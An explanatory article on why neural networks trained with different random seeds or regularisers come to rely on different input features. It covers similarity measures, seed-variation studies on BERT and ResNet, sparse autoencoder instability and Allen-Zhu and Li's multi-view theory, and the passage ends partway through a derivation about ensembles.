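# Why differently trained neural networks learn different features of the same input, and whether the differences can be used

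## What it means for two networks to use different features

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, using many adjustable numbers called weights. To train the network, a computer runs it on examples with known answers, called labels, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The computer repeats these steps thousands or millions of times, a procedure called gradient descent. Two networks can go through the same training on the same data, reach the same accuracy, and still depend on different properties of the input.

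The differences can begin before the first training step, because programmers draw the starting values of the weights at random. These values are the network's initialisation. A number called the random seed fixes the initialisation and, usually, the random order of the examples. The programmer may also add a regulariser, which is anything in training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. For instance, weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, dropout switches off random parts of the network at each step, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the examples, such as mirrored photographs.

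A feature is a property of the input that helps predict the label. The online essay *Different way classifiers can be diverse* uses the example of telling lions from huskies in photographs. A classifier could use colour (white or yellow-brown), terrain (snow or dirt), the plants in the background or the animal itself. Feature reliance is how much a network's output changes when someone alters one feature and leaves the rest of the input unchanged.

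If every husky in the collection stands in snow, a classifier that recognises the terrain and one that recognises the animal can both score 100 per cent. Their outputs would differ on a photograph of a husky on a beach. Statisticians call the existence of such equally accurate but different models the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a Rashomon set as all the models of a given type whose expected loss lies within a small margin of a reference model's. They then look for the lowest and highest reliance on a variable in that set. They tested this on COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, which they could not inspect directly. The range of reliance across well-fitting substitute models suggested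 that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS.

Fisher and colleagues left the computation of that range for neural networks as an open problem. Most experiments in this field instead train a handful of networks and compare them, which can show that two solutions differ but can't rule out a third.

### A model with two features

The smallest useful case has two features and two weights, w₁ and w₂, with feature 2 always 1.1 times feature 1. The model outputs the weighted sum of the features. Feature 1 is 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, and the target output is the same number, so the sign of the output gives the class. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 1.1 × w₂ = 1 fits these data exactly. These pairs form a straight line, and the data give no reason to prefer one pair over another.

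Model A starts gradient descent on squared error with weights (1, −1). Its output is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, which is 1.1 too low. The gradient is twice the error times the input (1, 1.1), so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 adds 0.22 to the first weight and 0.242 to the second. The weights are then (1.22, −0.758) and the output is 0.386. Each further step reduces the error to about 56 per cent of its previous size, and the weights settle at about (1.50, −0.45). Model B, trained the same way from (−1, 1), ends at about (−0.59, 1.45).

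Every gradient points along (1, 1.1), so training moves the weights only in that direction. The component of the initial weights at right angles to it, along (1.1, −1), does not change. The seed therefore determines which point on the line of exact fits the weights reach, however long training continues.

| Solution | Weights | Output, both features present | Feature 1 missing | Feature 2 missing | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
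|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1.50, −0.45) | 1 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 2.45 | 1.95 |
| Model B | (−0.59, 1.45) | 1 | 1.59 | −0.59 | 2.45 | 2.04 |
| Average of A and B | (0.45, 0.50) | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Smallest L1 fit | (0, 0.91) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

A feature is "missing" when its value is zero. Model A relies on feature 1, and feature 2 pushes its output toward the wrong class, so its output has the wrong sign when feature 1 is missing. Model B fails in the same way when feature 2 is missing. The average of the two outputs keeps the right sign when either feature is missing, but it drops to about half.

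The leftovers of A and B cancel exactly in the average because the two models started from mirror-image weights. With random starts centred on zero, the leftovers would cancel only roughly, but more closely as the number of models grows. Averaging the weights also gives the same result as averaging the outputs in a linear model, which is not true of a deep network.

Adding a penalty selects one of the exact fits. Minimising the sum of squared weights (the L2 penalty, equivalent here to weight decay) gives (0.45, 0.50), the same point as the average. Minimising the sum of absolute weights (the L1 penalty) gives (0, 0.91), a model that relies entirely on feature 2 and outputs zero without it. So on the same data, one standard regulariser spreads the model's reliance across both features and another concentrates it on one. The L1 solution uses feature 2 only because its values are larger; if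 feature 2 had been 0.9 times feature 1, the solution would have used feature 1 instead. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that even for linear models, the solution gradient descent reaches can depend on the scale of the inputs.

Given enough training, an L2 penalty of any strength also removes the effect of the seed in this example. If the loss includes λ times the sum of the squared weights, the best weights are (1, 1.1) divided by 2.21 + λ, whatever the initial weights were. For λ = 0.1, that is (0.43, 0.48). The effect of the initial weights shrinks at a rate proportional to λ, so some of it remains after a short run with a weak penalty.

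This works because the problem is convex. A loss is convex if, between any two settings of the weights, it never rises above the straight line joining their loss values. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) pictures this as a ball that rolls to the bottom from any starting place. The loss without a penalty is also convex, but its bottom is a level trough, so where the ball stops depends on where it started. The L2 penalty bends the trough so that it has a single lowest point.

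The training loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights. Reordering the neurons in a layer, and the next layer's weights to match, gives the same function at a different point in weight space, with worse settings in between. Both points have the same sum of squared weights, so an L2 penalty is the same for both. The penalty also doesn't generally merge solutions that use different features, and explaining which of those solutions a network learns requires a separate theory.

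### How researchers measure the difference

Researchers compare networks by their behaviour or by their internal activations, the numbers that the neurons produce for a given input, because comparing the weights directly does not work well. *Different way classifiers can be diverse* warns that two networks can have very different weights and both be colour classifiers. Yunis forced successive networks to use weight directions at right angles to those of earlier ones, but the later networks may have learned reordered copies of the same features.

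**Swapping or randomising a feature.** This is the closest to a direct measurement of reliance. In a swap test, the experimenter replaces one feature with its value from the other class and keeps the label. A network that relies entirely on that feature then gets every example wrong. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, randomise instead. They treat a feature as a coordinate or block of the input, redraw its values independently of the label, and measure accuracy again. In a balanced two-class task, a fall to 50 per cent, with no change when they randomise everything else, indicates exclusive reliance. Fisher and colleagues use a ratio, the loss after scrambling divided by the original loss, so that 1 means no reliance and 2 means that the loss doubles. (For models A and B the original loss is zero and the ratio has no value; a difference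 would do.)

Accuracy after a swap can be a misleading measure of how much a model relies on each feature. In the two-feature example, swapping feature 1 in the averaged model reduces the output from 1 to about 0.10, which still has the right sign, but swapping feature 2 reduces it to about −0.10, which is wrong. Accuracy alone would therefore suggest that the model relies only on feature 2, though it relies on the two almost equally. Shah and colleagues also compare the raw outputs before and after randomising, which would reveal the error.

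The larger limitation is that someone has to know the feature in advance and be able to edit it separately. It is hard to change the snow in a photograph without also changing the husky, which is one reason researchers use artificial test images, such as a handwritten digit joined to a photograph of a car or truck.

**Attribution maps** score each part of an input for its influence on the output. The simplest kind, a saliency map, is the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, describes a score that is the cosine of the angle between the absolute values of two networks' maps. For models A and B that score is 0.63, which looks like moderate agreement, but it is −0.63 if the signs are kept.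 A gradient also covers only small changes around one input, and a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. For example, the colour and texture of a lion's coat occupy the same pixels.

**Overlap of errors.** Disagreement is the share of inputs on which two networks give different answers. It can be measured without looking inside the networks or listing their features, but accuracy limits it, as Klabunde and colleagues stress. Two networks that are each right 95 per cent of the time can disagree on at most 10 per cent of inputs. If their mistakes are independent and the task has two equally common classes, they disagree on 9.5 per cent, which looks small even though it is close to the maximum. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each network predicts each class. Here it is 0.81, which also looks like strong agreement. Dividing the disagreement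 by the error rate gives a more informative figure of 1.9 out of a possible 2.

No correction helps when the features always occur together. Models A and B, for example, never disagree on their training data. Klabunde and colleagues note that high agreement may only mean the inputs are easy, and that differences tend to show on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data.

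**Linear probes.** A probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's frozen activations to find out what information they contain. It may find information that the network never uses. Yunis trained probes to tell car from truck on the activations of networks whose predictions depended almost entirely on the digit half of those joined images. The probes were right 65 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, though Yunis notes that these figures are probably too high because the probe was nearly as large as the original network. A successful probe shows that a feature is available to later layers, but a swap test is needed to show whether the output depends on it.

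**CKA.** Centred kernel alignment compares how two networks arrange the same inputs internally. Put the activations of a layer in a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per neuron, do the same for the other network in Y, and subtract each column's mean. The linear form that Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. An equivalent description is easier to picture. For each network, make a table of how similar every input is to every other input; CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It runs from 0 to 1. Reordering the neurons, rotating the activations or multiplying them all by a constant leaves it unchanged, so it avoids the trouble with comparing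 weights. Kornblith and colleagues showed that it can match corresponding layers of networks with different initialisations, where older indices failed.

CKA has more known defects than the other measures, partly because so many people have used it. It weights each direction of activation by how much the activations vary along it, so a feature that accounts for little of the variance can differ completely between two networks while barely changing the score. The choice of inputs matters just as much. If we treat the two weighted features in models A and B as a small hidden layer, CKA is exactly 1 on the training data, because both features rise and fall together, but only about 0.25 on the four inputs where the features vary independently.

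The CKA score can also be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to features. With few inputs per neuron, it drifts towards 1 even for unrelated random matrices. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes this bias and a corrected version of the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how irrelevant noise in one network's activations lowers the score between otherwise identical representations. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), two networks can rank all pairs of inputs by distance in the same order and still score below 1 because one of them stretches the distances unevenly.

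A middling CKA value is therefore hard to interpret. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a trained layer and measures how well the combined network performs. The two measures could differ considerably, and the paper concludes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning by themselves. This matters most when researchers deliberately train networks to have low CKA, because added noise would lower the score even if the networks learned no new features.

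## How much networks differ when only the random seed changes

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT on the same task 100 times, changing only the random choices. Google had already trained BERT on a large body of text, and fine-tuning means training such a "pretrained" model further on labelled examples of a task. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights but differed in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of one added layer, which turns BERT's activations into an answer.

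On MNLI, the standard test of judging whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, 100 copies of a network that differed only in random seed all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The copies also largely agreed on individual examples. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all 100 were wrong on 526. Two copies gave different labels to 6.9 per cent of the examples on average, which is about 0.43 times the error rate. If their mistakes were independent, that ratio would be about 1.8.

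McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to answer "entails" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This fails when the second sentence swaps the subject and object, because a doctor visiting a lawyer doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. On swapped pairs, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 17 points. On another type, with a prepositional phrase in the first sentence, it ranged from 4 to 76 per cent.

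The copies relied on word overlap to very different degrees, though most relied on it heavily. Their scores varied widely in only one of the six main categories in HANS and were fairly consistent in the other five. The seed also made almost no difference on passive sentences that break the overlap rule, where no copy scored above 4 per cent.

### Seeds in pretraining

McCoy and colleagues guessed that the copies would vary more if someone repeated the pretraining too. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) pretrained a larger BERT, with 340 million weights, five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on in-distribution data. They look for differences between these models with stress tests,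 which are inputs designed to expose one particular behaviour.

In one task, D'Amour and colleagues had 100 models, differing only in random seed, work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, where the sentence names one of them by profession. All 100 scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. A stress test then changed the pronoun's gender and measured how much each model's probability for the profession changed, which directly measures how much the model relies on gender. The correlation between these changes and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across models of different types, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model.

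Models from the same pretraining run tended to rely on gender to a similar degree, so part of that reliance was already in place before fine-tuning. It was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on the task (a rank correlation of 0.08). On the sentence-pair task, the rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was also close to zero (0.07), so someone who picked the best of the 100 models on the standard test would have learned almost nothing about how it handled syntax.

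Five pretraining runs is a small sample, and BERT is an old model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal et al., 2025) provides a larger set of runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training was generally very consistent across seeds, with a few outlying runs. However, even the largest of these models is small by the standards of 2026, and consistent training doesn't rule out differences like those D'Amour and colleagues found on narrow tests.

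### Different explanations and different outputs

Stress tests find only the differences that someone thought to test for. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed compared attribution maps instead. They fine-tuned DenseNet-121, an image network, to detect oedema (fluid build-up) in chest X-rays, and repeated the training with different seeds. Accuracy stayed near 76 per cent. They then made a map for each X-ray with SHAP, which scores parts of the input by how the output changes when those parts are altered or removed.

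To compare two networks, they trained a simple classifier to tell which network a map came from. Their consistency score is

C = 1 − 2 × |M − 0.5|

where M is that classifier's accuracy, averaged over pairs of networks. A score of 1 means that the classifier could only guess, and 0 means that it was always right. The X-ray networks scored 0.33, so the classifier was right about 83 per cent of the time. A second method of making maps, integrated gradients, gave 0.17.

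The abstract compares the 0.33 with a score of 0.94 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, but the 0.94 comes from handwritten digits, a different dataset from the one behind the 0.33. Single neural networks scored between 0 and 0.07 on those digits, so the gap on the same data is wider. The gap is less surprising than it sounds because training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so the seed barely affects the result, as with the L2 penalty in the two-feature model.

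A more serious problem is that the score measures how easily a classifier can tell two sets of maps apart, which isn't the same as how much they differ. If one network's maps were always slightly brighter at a single pixel, the classifier could identify them every time and the consistency would be 0, even if both networks relied on the same features. Watson and colleagues conclude that the networks learn different features. The X-ray maps do differ in places that matter, including the lungs and the heart, but the consistency figures don't measure how much.

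Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared the outputs of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained three image networks, with accuracies from 64 to 90 per cent, saved copies of each during training, and counted how often two copies labelled the same image differently. Copies from the same run mostly agreed, while networks from different random starts disagreed much more.

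"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" compares training from a new random start with four ways of getting different networks from a single training run. Two of these move the final weights in random directions or apply dropout to them. The other two draw new weights from different kinds of distribution fitted to weights from the last part of training. At the same accuracy, none of the four produced as much disagreement in predictions as a new random start, even when the disagreement was divided by the error rate. The advantage of a new start was larger on harder datasets and with stronger networks.

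These results show that separately trained networks make different mistakes, which matters for ensembles, but they don't identify the features behind those mistakes. Two networks that rely on the same features could still disagree on images that fit two classes almost equally well.

### The case for sameness

Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, start from the opposite view, that networks from different random starts typically learn very similar functions. Fort and colleagues had found that the weights of such networks are almost at right angles to each other, but reordering the neurons of a single network can also turn its weights almost at right angles to where they were. Benzing and colleagues therefore reordered the neurons of one network to match another's, then followed the straight line between the two sets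 of weights. In fully connected networks, they found no significant rise in loss along this line, which means the two solutions lay in the same valley of the loss. Even when they matched two untrained networks in this way and averaged their weights, the resulting network classified significantly better than chance.

Two networks in the same loss valley can still use different features. Models A and B in the two-feature example do, even though the loss is zero everywhere on the straight line between them. Benzing and colleagues also note that training with large learning rates seems to reach diverse solutions.

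In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), Keller Jordan gives a separate argument that networks trained from different seeds perform similarly. When one run scores slightly higher than another, it may only have been lucky on that test set, and the advantage would vanish on a fresh one from the same source. Jordan fine-tuned the smaller BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but Jordan estimates that only 0.21 would remain with unlimited test examples, so about 93 per cent of the variance was noise from the test set. The 15 per cent of seeds that scored best on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

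The larger BERT, by contrast, had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, of which an estimated 2.08 would remain, so runs with different seeds did differ in quality. Jordan attributes this to the instability of fine-tuning that model.

### Why both can be true

Networks trained with different seeds can disagree on many test examples and still have almost the same accuracy, because the differences average out over a large test set. Suppose a newly trained network gets test example i right with probability pᵢ, independently of the other examples. Over n examples, the variance of its accuracy is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) divided by n². The probability that exactly one of two such networks gets example i right is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If this happens on a share c of the examples on average, the standard deviation of the accuracy is √(c / (2n)).

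D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. Two copies gave different labels to 16.0 per cent of the 50,000 test photographs. The share c can't be larger than that, so luck alone would give a standard deviation in accuracy of at most 0.13 points, and the measured figure was 0.11. Two copies could disagree on about one photograph in six and still have nearly equal accuracies, because each was right about equally often where they disagreed.

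The same copies behaved differently on ImageNet-C, which contains artificially damaged versions of the same photographs. If the average accuracy on n images is a, chance errors that are independent from image to image can't produce a standard deviation in accuracy above √(a(1 − a) / n). The table compares that limit with the standard deviation that D'Amour and colleagues measured at the strongest level of damage.

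| Test photographs | Mean accuracy (%) | Measured standard deviation (points) | Most that independent luck could give (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 75.9 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 0.13 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 0.18 |

On pixelated photographs the spread is about 13 times the ceiling. Some copies must be better than others across many images, as we would expect if some relied more than others on something that pixelation destroys. We can't tell from the figures what that is. The brightness change barely separates the copies, so an out-of-distribution test reveals differences between seeds only if it disturbs evidence that the copies use unequally.

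Pairs of copies disagreed on 50.9 per cent of the images in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. That is about three times as often as on ImageNet, but the copies also made about three times as many errors. Disagreement divided by error rate barely changes, from 0.66 on ImageNet to 0.69 on ObjectNet, so the extra disagreement is weak evidence that the seed matters more on ObjectNet. D'Amour and colleagues had better evidence from a permutation test, which checks whether the copies' accuracies vary more than they would if the errors fell at random among the copies. The accuracies did on ObjectNet (p = 0.002), but not clearly on ImageNet (p = 0.203). Even so, their standard deviation on ObjectNet was only 0.2 points.

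Jordan's argument and the BERT results are therefore compatible. Most of the spread in networks' scores on a standard test can be luck, even when the same networks differ a great deal on inputs where two features that usually occur together do not. In medicine, a new camera may be enough to produce such inputs. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to grade eye disease from photographs of the retina. For two of the networks, they plotted how well the predicted probabilities matched the true rates of disease. The curves were nearly identical for the four types of camera in the training data and clearly different for a fifth.

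### When in training the difference is settled

To find out when two training runs separate, researchers train one network for a while, copy it, and finish training the copies on differently ordered data. Then they measure the loss along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the loss stays low, the copies are "linearly mode-connected", and people usually say they lie in the same basin.

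*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes a 2020 experiment that trained copies of a network with different data orders and data augmentation. Copies that separated after a certain point early in training stayed connected, while those that separated before it ended with high loss between them.

Yunis explains mode connectivity through the singular vectors of the weight matrices. A weight matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which picks up one direction in the input and produces one direction in the output. These directions are the matrix's singular vectors, and each part's strength is its singular value. Yunis reports that the top singular vectors, those of the strongest parts, stabilize earlier in training than the rest. On this account, copies of the network made after the top singular vectors stabilize share those vectors and differ mostly in the weaker parts.

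The copies still differ in many ways. Yunis trained 300 copies of LeNet, a small image network, from a late branching point and checked how many independent directions their final weights spread over. The number showed no sign of a limit, since each new copy differed from the earlier ones in some new direction, although all of them lay in one basin.

Networks that share an early start can still learn different features. The 100 BERT copies did so even though they shared a complete pretraining run. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up study that grouped those copies by accuracy on the word-overlap sentences and, separately, by mode connectivity. The groups were essentially the same, with the copies that used syntax in one basin and those that used the shortcut in another. So pretraining had not determined which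 of the two strategies a copy would use on a new task.

McCoy and colleagues varied the added layer's starting weights and the data order together, so we can't tell from their experiment which caused the differences. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) separated the two on an artificial problem called parity, in which the label depends on whether an odd number of certain hidden bits are on. Initialisation strongly affected how much training a network needed to succeed, and networks with the same initialisation needed similar amounts even when they saw different examples. However, training time is a narrower question than which features a network learns, and parity has only one correct set of bits to find.

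Training for longer doesn't seem to make runs more similar. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) varied the length of training on CIFAR-10 from 50 to 2,000 passes through the data. The variance in performance between runs stayed about the same, and their internal activations became slightly less similar. Models A and B, trained without a penalty, also remain different from each other.

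### Different algorithms for the same sum

Small networks trained on modular addition are among the few whose full computation researchers can write down. Modular addition is addition on a clock face with n hours, so when n = 12, the sum 9 + 5 gives 2. The networks learn to place each number a on a circle at an angle of 2πka/n, where the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. A network usually uses several frequencies, and which ones it uses depends on the seed.

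Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found two ways networks then compute the answer from the two angles. In the "clock" algorithm, the network multiplies sines and cosines to add the angles, using identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. In the "pizza" algorithm, it takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer.

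In the pizza algorithm, the midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos((α − β)/2)|, which is zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. A pizza network gets no signal from that frequency for such pairs and has to rely on its other frequencies. The clock algorithm doesn't have this problem. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's settings or initialisation could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and that some networks ran both in parallel.

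*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) argues that the different algorithms networks learn for modular addition are variants of one method. In this account, each group of neurons narrows the answer to an approximate set of candidates, and the network combines several such sets until one answer stands out. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. The frequencies and other details still vary with the seed, so whether two networks have the same algorithm depends on how much of that detail the description leaves out.

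### Sparse autoencoders have seeds of their own

To read features in larger language models, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. It converts an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as

ĥ = Wz + b

where each column of W is a fixed direction and b is a constant vector. Training reduces the squared difference between h and ĥ. Each entry of z is called a feature, and ideally it has a simple meaning, such as being non-zero only when the text is about music. This is a looser sense of the word than feature reliance requires, since the language model's output may hardly depend on that direction.

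An autoencoder has its own random initialisation, so its features can change even when the language model stays the same. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, using the same data in the same order. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. They counted a feature as recurring in another autoencoder if the cosine between its direction and one in the other autoencoder was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

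About 52 per cent of the features were stable, recurring in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, and about 10 per cent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent. The unstable features tended to respond to surface patterns such as fragments of words. Removing them did little harm to the model's predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable features did much more. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8 per cent.

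Other studies give very different match rates, mostly because they use autoencoders of different sizes. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which about 30 per cent of features matched between large autoencoders. Their own autoencoder had 15 features, and on average 93.3 per cent of them matched across five seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) varied the size instead of the seed. About 70 per cent of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 features. They argue that a language model has a definite set of basic features and that larger autoencoders recover more of them, starting with the most common.

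Gerasimov and colleagues offer a geometric reason why some features don't recur across seeds. Suppose several of the model's real features lie in one plane. An autoencoder can describe points in that plane using many different sets of directions. Training with a different seed may produce a different set, but every set spans the same plane. Such a plane is a subspace, which means all the points that can be reached by combining some set of directions.

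Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly with every seed, but the features they learned for the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the leading directions among one autoencoder's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of the others. However, this shared region is far larger than a plane. Its effective dimension was around 60 per cent of the whole space, and two regions of that size would overlap a good deal by chance. The researchers say they haven't shown that this mechanism causes every unstable feature.

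This variation makes it harder to compare two language models using autoencoders, because some autoencoder features would differ even if the models were identical. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites a case in which 146 autoencoder features passed a strict significance test, yet the strongest of them ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds. The paper also criticizes studies of how further training changes a language model, because they don't compare the change with the ordinary variation between repeated runs. A fair comparison needs at least two baselines: several autoencoders trained on one model, and several models trained the same way.

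## How the random start decides between equally easy features

A network large enough to learn every useful feature in its training data often learns only some of them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) offer an explanation in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* and prove it for a simplified network and dataset. They argue that a network stops learning features once it classifies its training examples correctly, and that its initialisation determines which features it has learned by then.

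The theory is about multi-view data, in which most examples have several features that are each enough to determine the right label, and some examples have only one. In Allen-Zhu and Li's illustration, a car can be recognised from its wheels, headlights or windows alone. Most photographs of cars show all three, but one taken from the front may show no wheels.

### Training on a small multi-view dataset

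Suppose two classes have two features each, v₁ and v₂ for class 1 and v₃ and v₄ for class 2. In 80 per cent of the examples, both features of the right class appear at strength 1. In another 10 per cent only the first appears, and in the last 10 per cent only the second. Every example also contains one feature from the other class at strength 0.1, much as a car's headlights can look a little like a cat's eyes. The rest of the input is random noise.

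Early in training, the network learns one feature of each class, say v₁ and v₃. These two are enough to classify 90 per cent of the training examples, namely all those that show both features of their class and half of those that show only one.

These examples then almost stop affecting the weights. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right label. Its gradient with respect to the output for that label has size 1 − p, so it is a fiftieth as large for an example with p = 0.99 as for one with p = 0.5. Most of the examples that the network now gets right also contain v₂ or v₄, but their gradients are too small for the network to learn either feature from them.

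The other 10 per cent of the examples still produce a gradient, but there are too few of them to teach the network a new feature. It memorises them instead. Each example's noise is a pattern that no other example shares, so the network can fit the label by responding to that pattern. Training accuracy reaches 100 per cent. New examples come with new noise, so the memorised patterns are useless on them, and test accuracy stays at about 90 per cent. (With only two classes, some of the test examples that lack the learned feature would be ties rather than errors, because the trace from the other class may also be a feature that the network hasn't learned. With many classes, there is nearly always some wrong class with a trace that the network responds to.)

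A network with another seed might learn v₂ and v₄. It would have the same training and test accuracy as the first, but exactly one of the two would be right on 20 per cent of the test set. D'Amour and colleagues also found nearly equal accuracy and frequent disagreement on ImageNet.

### How the initial weights pick the winner

Each neuron has a vector of weights, and each feature is a direction in the input. Their inner product, called the overlap, measures how strongly the neuron responds to the feature. At the start, all overlaps are small and random. The outcome for each class depends on how its neurons' largest overlap with the first feature compares with their largest overlap with the second.

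A small difference between these two numbers grows during training because of the shape of the activation function, which turns a neuron's input into its output. Allen-Zhu and Li use a smoothed version of the common ReLU function. It is zero for negative inputs and a straight line for large ones, and in between it is proportional to the input raised to a power q, which is 4 in their main example. If a neuron has a small overlap a with a feature, its output is then proportional to a⁴, and the gradient that increases a is proportional to a³. In suitable units of time,

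da/dt = S a³, so a(t) = a₀ / √(1 − 2S a₀² t)

where a₀ is the overlap at the start and S measures how often and how strongly the feature appears in the training data. The overlap stays small for a long time and then shoots up at about t = 1/(2S a₀²).

Suppose S = 1 for both features and the best overlaps at the start are 0.11 for the first and 0.10 for the second. The first overlap rises sharply at about t = 41, when the second has only reached 0.24. The network then classifies most examples of the class correctly, so the gradient fades and the second overlap doesn't rise sharply at t = 50, as it otherwise would have. The network ends up relying only on the first feature, whose overlap was just 10 per cent larger at the start.

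The general condition in the proof has the same form. Up to a small margin, feature 1 wins if its best initial overlap is larger than feature 2's best initial overlap times (S₂/S₁)^(1/(q−2)). When the two features are equally strong, this factor is 1, so the feature with the larger overlap wins and each has an even chance. A stronger feature has better odds, but the weaker one can still win with some seeds.

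In the linear model with two features, by contrast, the initial difference between models A and B survived training but never grew.

### The theorems

The formal version has k classes, with k very large. Each input has k² patches, which are vectors of numbers, like small squares cut from an image. Each class has two features, and all 2k feature directions are at right angles. A feature appears in only a few patches. In a multi-view example, each of the right class's two features has a total strength of at least 1 across its patches, and the few features of other classes that appear have at most 0.4 each. In a single-view example, one of the right class's two features is weak, and so are any features of other classes that appear. A share μ of the examples is single-view.

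Every patch also contains a small amount of every feature as noise, up to k^(−1.5). A linear classifier adds up all k² patches, so the total noise could reach k^0.5, far more than the signal. The smoothed ReLU raises very small inputs to the fourth power, which makes the noise negligible.

The network has two layers. Its output for class i is

F_i(X) = Σ_r Σ_p σ(⟨w_{i,r}, x_p⟩)

where x_p is a patch, w_{i,r} is the weight vector of the r-th neuron for class i, and σ is the smoothed ReLU. Every neuron looks at every patch, as in a convolutional network. The weights start as independent Gaussian random numbers, and gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss trains them. Allen-Zhu and Li prove four results, each of which holds with probability close to 1.

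| Model | Training accuracy | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 100% | Between 0.49μ and 0.51μ |
| Ensemble of separately trained networks | 100% | At most 0.001μ |
| Single network distilled from the ensemble | 100% | At most 0.001μ |
| Self-distilled network | 100% | At most 0.26μ |

(Their introduction gives a looser bound of 0.01μ for the ensemble and the distilled network.)

A single network misses one feature of almost every class, so it is wrong on about half of the single-view examples, whatever its seed. An ensemble misses a feature only if all its networks do. For a given class, L networks all learn the first feature with probability (1/2)^L and all learn the second with the same probability, so the chance that they all miss the same one is

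2 × (1/2)^L = 2^(1−L)

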